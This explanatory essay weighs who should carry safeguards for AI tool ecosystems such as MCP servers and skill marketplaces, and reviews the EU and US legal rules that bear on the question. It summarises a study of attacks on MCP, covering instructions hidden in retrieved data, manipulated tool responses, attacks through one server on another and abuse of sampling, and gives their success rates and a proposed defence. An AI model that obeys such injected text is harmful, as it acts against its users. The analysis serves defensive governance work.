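Suppose 1,000 developers build on one platform, and a safeguard costs each of them $2,000. Each developer who leaves it out causes an expected $5,000 of harm to users. The platform requires the safeguard in its documentation, but nobody checks, and only 40% of developers add it.

Now suppose the operator spends $500,000 to build a safeguard for everyone, and developers stop adding their own. A good version prevents 90% of the harm and blocks legitimate uses worth $200 per developer. A poor version prevents 30% of the harm and blocks legitimate uses worth $3,000 per developer. All these numbers are invented.

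| Cost | Left to developers | Good platform safeguard | Poor platform safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the safeguard | $0.8 million | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Blocking legitimate uses | $0 | $0.2 million | $3.0 million |
| Remaining harm | $3.0 million | $0.5 million | $3.5 million |
| Total | $3.8 million | $1.2 million | $7.0 million |

The good platform safeguard costs less than a third as much as leaving safeguards to developers, while the poor one costs nearly twice as much. If wrongful blocking costs $200 per developer, the platform's safeguard is cheaper once it prevents more than 38% of the harm. If it prevents 90%, it remains cheaper until wrongful blocking costs $2,800 per developer.

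The example also shows why the written requirement achieves little. Spending $2,000 to prevent $5,000 of harm is worthwhile overall, but the developer pays the $2,000 while users bear the $5,000 of harm. If developers had to pay for the harm, all of them would add the safeguard, at a total cost of $2 million. An operator could get a similar result by checking every developer. At $300 per check, this would bring the total to $2.3 million, which is worse than the good platform safeguard but much better than an unchecked rule.

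### Sorting the requirements

Who should carry each safeguard depends mainly on who has the necessary information, who can act on it, and how many legitimate uses a common rule would block.

| Requirement | Who should carry it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation before destructive actions | Host application, with the publisher as a backup | It can stop any call before it leaves |
| Accurate descriptions and labels | Publisher, with tests by the directory | The publisher knows the code, but has little to lose from a false label |
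| Input checks and access control | Publisher | These checks run on the publisher's server |
| Minimal data collection | Host application for what it sends, publisher for what it keeps | Each controls a different stage |
| Verified identity | Directory | One check serves every user |
| No hidden instructions | Directory and host application | A publisher who hides instructions won't report them |
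| No harmful change after review | Directory for files; publisher for remote code, with repeated tests | The directory can fix the version of a file but not of a remote server |
| Suitable content for children | Integrator, with the model provider blocking the worst content | The integrator knows the audience, and the provider handles every reply |

The case for central control is clearest for confirmation, because only about a third of the open-source host applications that Majeed and colleagues examined could pause a call for approval. The publisher still needs a backup for effects the host can't detect, such as when a "send" function also cancels an order.

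Input checks are the clearest case for making the developer responsible for a safeguard. A host application may refuse an obviously dangerous command, but it can't check whether a customer number is valid in a publisher's database. The developer builds the safeguard in such cases, but the directory's operator can still test it at its own expense by sending the server bad inputs, and refuse to list the server if it accepts them.

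### Whether implementers can fix MCP's weaknesses

*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026), an academic study, argues that MCP's specification has three weaknesses that careful implementation alone can't remove. The study favours a central fix, as OX Security does in the narrower dispute over how MCP starts local programs.

1. Servers declare their own capabilities, and nobody verifies them.
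2. A server can ask the host's model to write something for it, a feature called sampling, and the model may receive the request in the same form as a message from the user.
3. When several servers are connected, text from one can lead the model to misuse another.

The researchers ran 847 attack scenarios on five servers and three models. They adapted 710 of the scenarios from two existing test collections and wrote 137 for MCP. For comparison, they used the same attack texts on equivalent tools connected directly, without MCP. They then repeated the attacks with AttestMCP, their proposed extension. It adds signed certificates that list what a server may do, authenticates each message, marks requests that come from a server, and prompts the user for permission before data passes from one server to another.

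| Attack | Without MCP | With MCP | With AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in retrieved data | 31.2% | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| Manipulated tool response | 28.4% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| Attack through one server on another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| Abuse of sampling | Not applicable | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Overall success rate | 26.4% | 52.8% | 12.4% |

Maloyan and Namiot summarise the effect of MCP as an increase of 23–41%. These figures are percentage points, and the range leaves out the first row, where the increase was 16.6 points. It is also hard to see why a model would obey the same hidden instruction more often when it arrives through MCP, since the model receives only the text that the host application passes on. A difference in how the two test set-ups presented that text could explain part of the result.

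The researchers' defence weakens the claim that implementers can't fix the problem. They built it as an add-on to the client, so a host application's developer could probably add much of it without waiting for a new protocol. They accept that a host could mark messages that come from servers, but object that the specification leaves this to the host and that none of the three hosts they examined (Claude Desktop, Cursor and Continue) did it. This is a good argument for making the marking compulsory. A developer couldn't introduce certificates alone, because they work only if many companies recognise the same issuers.

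Blocking data from moving between servers also stops agents from completing some legitimate tasks. With no restriction, the test agents completed 94.2% of legitimate tasks, and 61.3% of attacks across servers succeeded. Asking the user each time reduced these figures to 87.4% and 31.7%. A complete block reduced them to 61.8% and 8.7%, so about a third of the tasks that had worked no longer did.

AttestMCP asks the user by default, yet its reported success rate for attacks across servers is 8.7%, the same as with a complete block. The overall figure of 12.4% may therefore come from a setting that makes the agent much less useful. AttestMCP also assumes that users read every prompt carefully. The study tested the December 2024 specification and models from that year, and MCP has since removed the handshake in which servers declared their capabilities. The exact percentages are probably out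 of date, but the trade-off between isolation and usefulness is likely to remain.

### Proposed duties for marketplaces

Some proposals concern the directory. Bouzoukas (2026), in *If an Agent Extension Can Act as You, Marketplaces Need Minimum Duties*, imagines a finance team whose invoice tool forwards a confidential attachment to a supplier. Nobody can establish which extension ran or what else it sent. Bouzoukas, who works on platform governance, thinks a marketplace should be able to answer four questions from its own records: what ran, what access it had, what it changed, and when it was stopped. He proposes six minimum duties:

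- verify publishers and track versions
- disclose in plain language what an extension can access
- limit risky actions by default
- give users a readable history of what happened
- be able to disable an extension so that it actually stops
- remove abusive extensions within a stated time and notify the people affected

The duties suit a company like OpenAI, which runs both the directory and the host application, so it can record each call and stop sending them. A directory that only distributes skills has much less control. It can remove a listing, but the copies on users' machines keep working unless the host application checks a list of banned skills. It also can't notify people who installed a skill without an account.

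Bouzoukas wants marketplaces to publish the share of extensions with verified publishers and clear disclosures, and the typical time taken to disable and remove a malicious one. That time depends on when counting starts. In the Paperclip case, it was under 12 hours from Zenity's report but about three weeks from the harmful change. Counting from the report would make a directory that never looks for malware seem fast. Bouzoukas would let independent reviewers sample the underlying records, which could reveal such cases.

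He would enforce the duties through consumer protection law and public procurement. For example, a government could refuse to buy agents that rely on marketplaces without adequate records. He accepts that such standards can protect large companies if compliance turns into a proprietary badge, but thinks small marketplaces could meet these basic ones.

In *Moderating model marketplaces* (2023), Gorwa and Veale found the same gap between written rules and enforcement on sites where people share AI models. A face-swapping tool on GitHub carried a notice that it was not for unethical uses, while some contributors worked on it from anonymous accounts. Hugging Face let uploaders require users to accept a licence and give contact details, but did not verify those details. Gorwa and Veale call this possible "friction theatre". Civitai, a site for image models, promised human review of new images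 from models that depict real people or minors, but seemed to rely on uploaders to mark those models. As with a read-only label, the people most likely to cause harm could avoid review by not marking their models.

Enforcement can also go wrong. Hugging Face removed a model that imitated Xi Jinping's singing voice, citing a ban on political activities in the licence of the software the model was built on. Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether the removal request resulted from official pressure, but a rule that nobody normally enforces is useful to someone who wants one particular item removed. Gorwa and Veale recommend that, at a minimum, marketplaces recognise only an approved list of licences whose terms they could enforce in principle.

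Their main practical proposal is a standard "evidence pack", a form that sets out what a complaint about a model should contain. It would help outsiders such as Rodriguez and colleagues, whom OpenAI told to report custom chatbots one at a time. It would also help small marketplaces, which can't investigate everything themselves (Civitai reportedly had fewer than ten employees).

Developers also need a way to object, because most can't count on a public outcry when a platform removes their work. In 2020 GitHub removed youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos, after a complaint from the music industry. It restored the program after a public outcry and apparently on legal advice, then set up a $1 million fund to help developers contest similar complaints.

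### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, assigns duties by role. A "provider" develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system in its work. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or are part of certain regulated products.

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, an integrator that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties. The original provider must then cooperate and supply information and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Companies that supply tools or components for a high-risk system must also agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and access the provider needs, with an exception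 for many free and open-source components.

A written ban on high-risk uses therefore helps the operator, and the article doesn't explicitly require the operator to have enforced it. But under the Act, a system's purpose also depends on how the company advertises it, so a ban would be less convincing if the company's sales material recommended the banned use.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Providers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, including giving integrators documentation on what a model can and can't do.

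The Act will do little for users of an ordinary mail tool, because such a tool is unlikely to count as high-risk. It also has no category designed for directories. Gorwa and Veale suggest that a marketplace might count as a "distributor", but think this would conflict with EU rules that protect websites from liability for what users upload. They note that regulators will still be able to order takedowns.

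### EU rules for online marketplaces

Those protections are in the Digital Services Act (DSA). A company that hosts other people's material is not liable for illegal items unless it knows about them and fails to act quickly. Gorwa and Veale explain that the knowledge must be specific. A notice must allow a "diligent economic operator" to recognise the illegality without a detailed legal or factual examination. A report identifying the line in a skill that downloads a password stealer would probably meet this standard. A report that a tool's label seems wrong might not, because someone would have to test the tool, and a false label isn't necessarily illegal.

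A directory doesn't lose this protection merely by searching for illegal items on its own initiative, so fear of liability is a poor reason not to check. The DSA does not, however, impose a general duty to monitor.

However, an unenforced rule can hurt the operator. The DSA requires platforms to apply the restrictions in their terms in a diligent, objective and proportionate way. Gorwa and Veale note that this duty also covers platforms with fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU, the threshold for the strictest rules. An operator probably doesn't have to catch every violation, but it would struggle to call its conduct diligent if it removed one romantic chatbot and left hundreds of similar ones up after receiving a list of them.

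Marketplaces where consumers make contracts with traders have further duties, unless they are small companies. They must collect traders' identity details and try to verify them, have traders declare that they will offer only lawful products, and make reasonable efforts to check listings at random against official databases of illegal products. A marketplace that learns it carried an illegal product must inform recent buyers whose contact details it has. These duties resemble several of Bouzoukas's. They clearly apply to a shop that sells talking toys from other companies, but it is less clear whether installing a free plugin counts as making a contract with a trader.

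### The new EU product liability directive

The new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including cloud software, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they weren't negligent. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

The directive counts destroyed or corrupted personal data as damage, so it could cover the mailbox case. If "clean_up_inbox" deleted years of family mail because the host application relied on a false label and sent the call without asking, the user could sue the tool's publisher. She could also sue the company behind the host application, arguing that people are entitled to expect an assistant to ask before it deletes their mail. She might recover nothing if she could restore the mail from a free backup. The directive doesn't cover data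 used for professional purposes or compensate for a loss of privacy alone.

Merely requiring publishers to ask for confirmation would not protect the company behind the host application from her claim. A warning that users install tools at their own risk would not help either, because the directive forbids companies to exclude their liability to an injured person by contract. The requirement might even hurt the company, since it is evidence that the company knew of the danger and considered confirmation necessary. The requirement could help later, if the company pays the user and then tries to recover the money from the publisher.

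A company that only runs a directory faces less risk of liability. The directive can make it liable if its listing leads an average consumer to think the tool comes from the directory or from someone under its control. Even then, it can avoid liability by identifying a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the injured person's request.

The directive covers software but not information, such as the text of an e-book. A skill that consists only of written instructions is text that works like a program, so courts may have to decide whether it counts as software or information.

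### US law on deceptive claims and platform immunity

The United States has no federal equivalent of these EU rules for AI directories. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies mainly on a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions.

In the closest precedent, the FTC accused Facebook in 2011 of selling developers a "Verified Apps" badge without checking the security of their apps any more than it checked other apps. Facebook settled that complaint along with several others. A directory that advertised safety reviews and didn't carry them out would risk a similar complaint. Anthropic's disclaimer about its Verified label reduces that risk, if users see the disclaimer.

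An operator can also break the law without making a false claim. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The FTC applied this test to app stores that let children run up charges in games without a parent's consent. In 2014, Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million and Google at least $19 million, and in 2016 a court found Amazon liable. Outside developers had made many of the games, but the stores controlled the payment step and could have asked for a password. A host application similarly controls the dialog before a tool call, so a rule telling developers to obtain consent would be a weak defence.

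Operators have much stronger protection against private lawsuits. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, an online service may not be treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Gorwa and Veale call the US regime a "significant global anomaly" because it protects companies even after they learn about most kinds of harmful content. If a user sued a directory only for listing a harmful skill, the directory would probably rely on Section 230. A rule against such skills would neither create nor remove that protection. Section 230 also protects companies that remove objectionable material in good faith.

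Promises to users are different because users may be able to sue when a platform breaks them. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), users who had lost money to fraudulent advertisements argued that Meta had broken a promise in its terms to act against such content. A federal appeals court allowed their contract claims to proceed despite Section 230, but rejected their other claims that would have treated Meta as a publisher. In *Estate of Bride v. Yolo* (2024), the same court let users sue over an app's broken promise to unmask and ban bullies.

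The wording and audience of a rule therefore matter. A user would struggle to present "Publishers must ask before deleting data" as a promise, because it instructs developers, whereas "We manually review every plugin" is a statement to users that hurts the operator if it is false. Operators thus have an incentive to demand a lot from developers while promising users very little. Anthropic's directory terms, which reserve a right to test but accept no duty to monitor, fit this pattern.

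Section 230 may also protect host applications less than directories. It covers information from someone else, whereas a host application that sends a delete call carries out an action its own model selected. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a teenager's death to proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI. The judge also let a claim proceed against Google as an alleged component supplier. This was an early ruling in one case, but a model provider can't safely assume that its terms of use leave all liability with the integrator.
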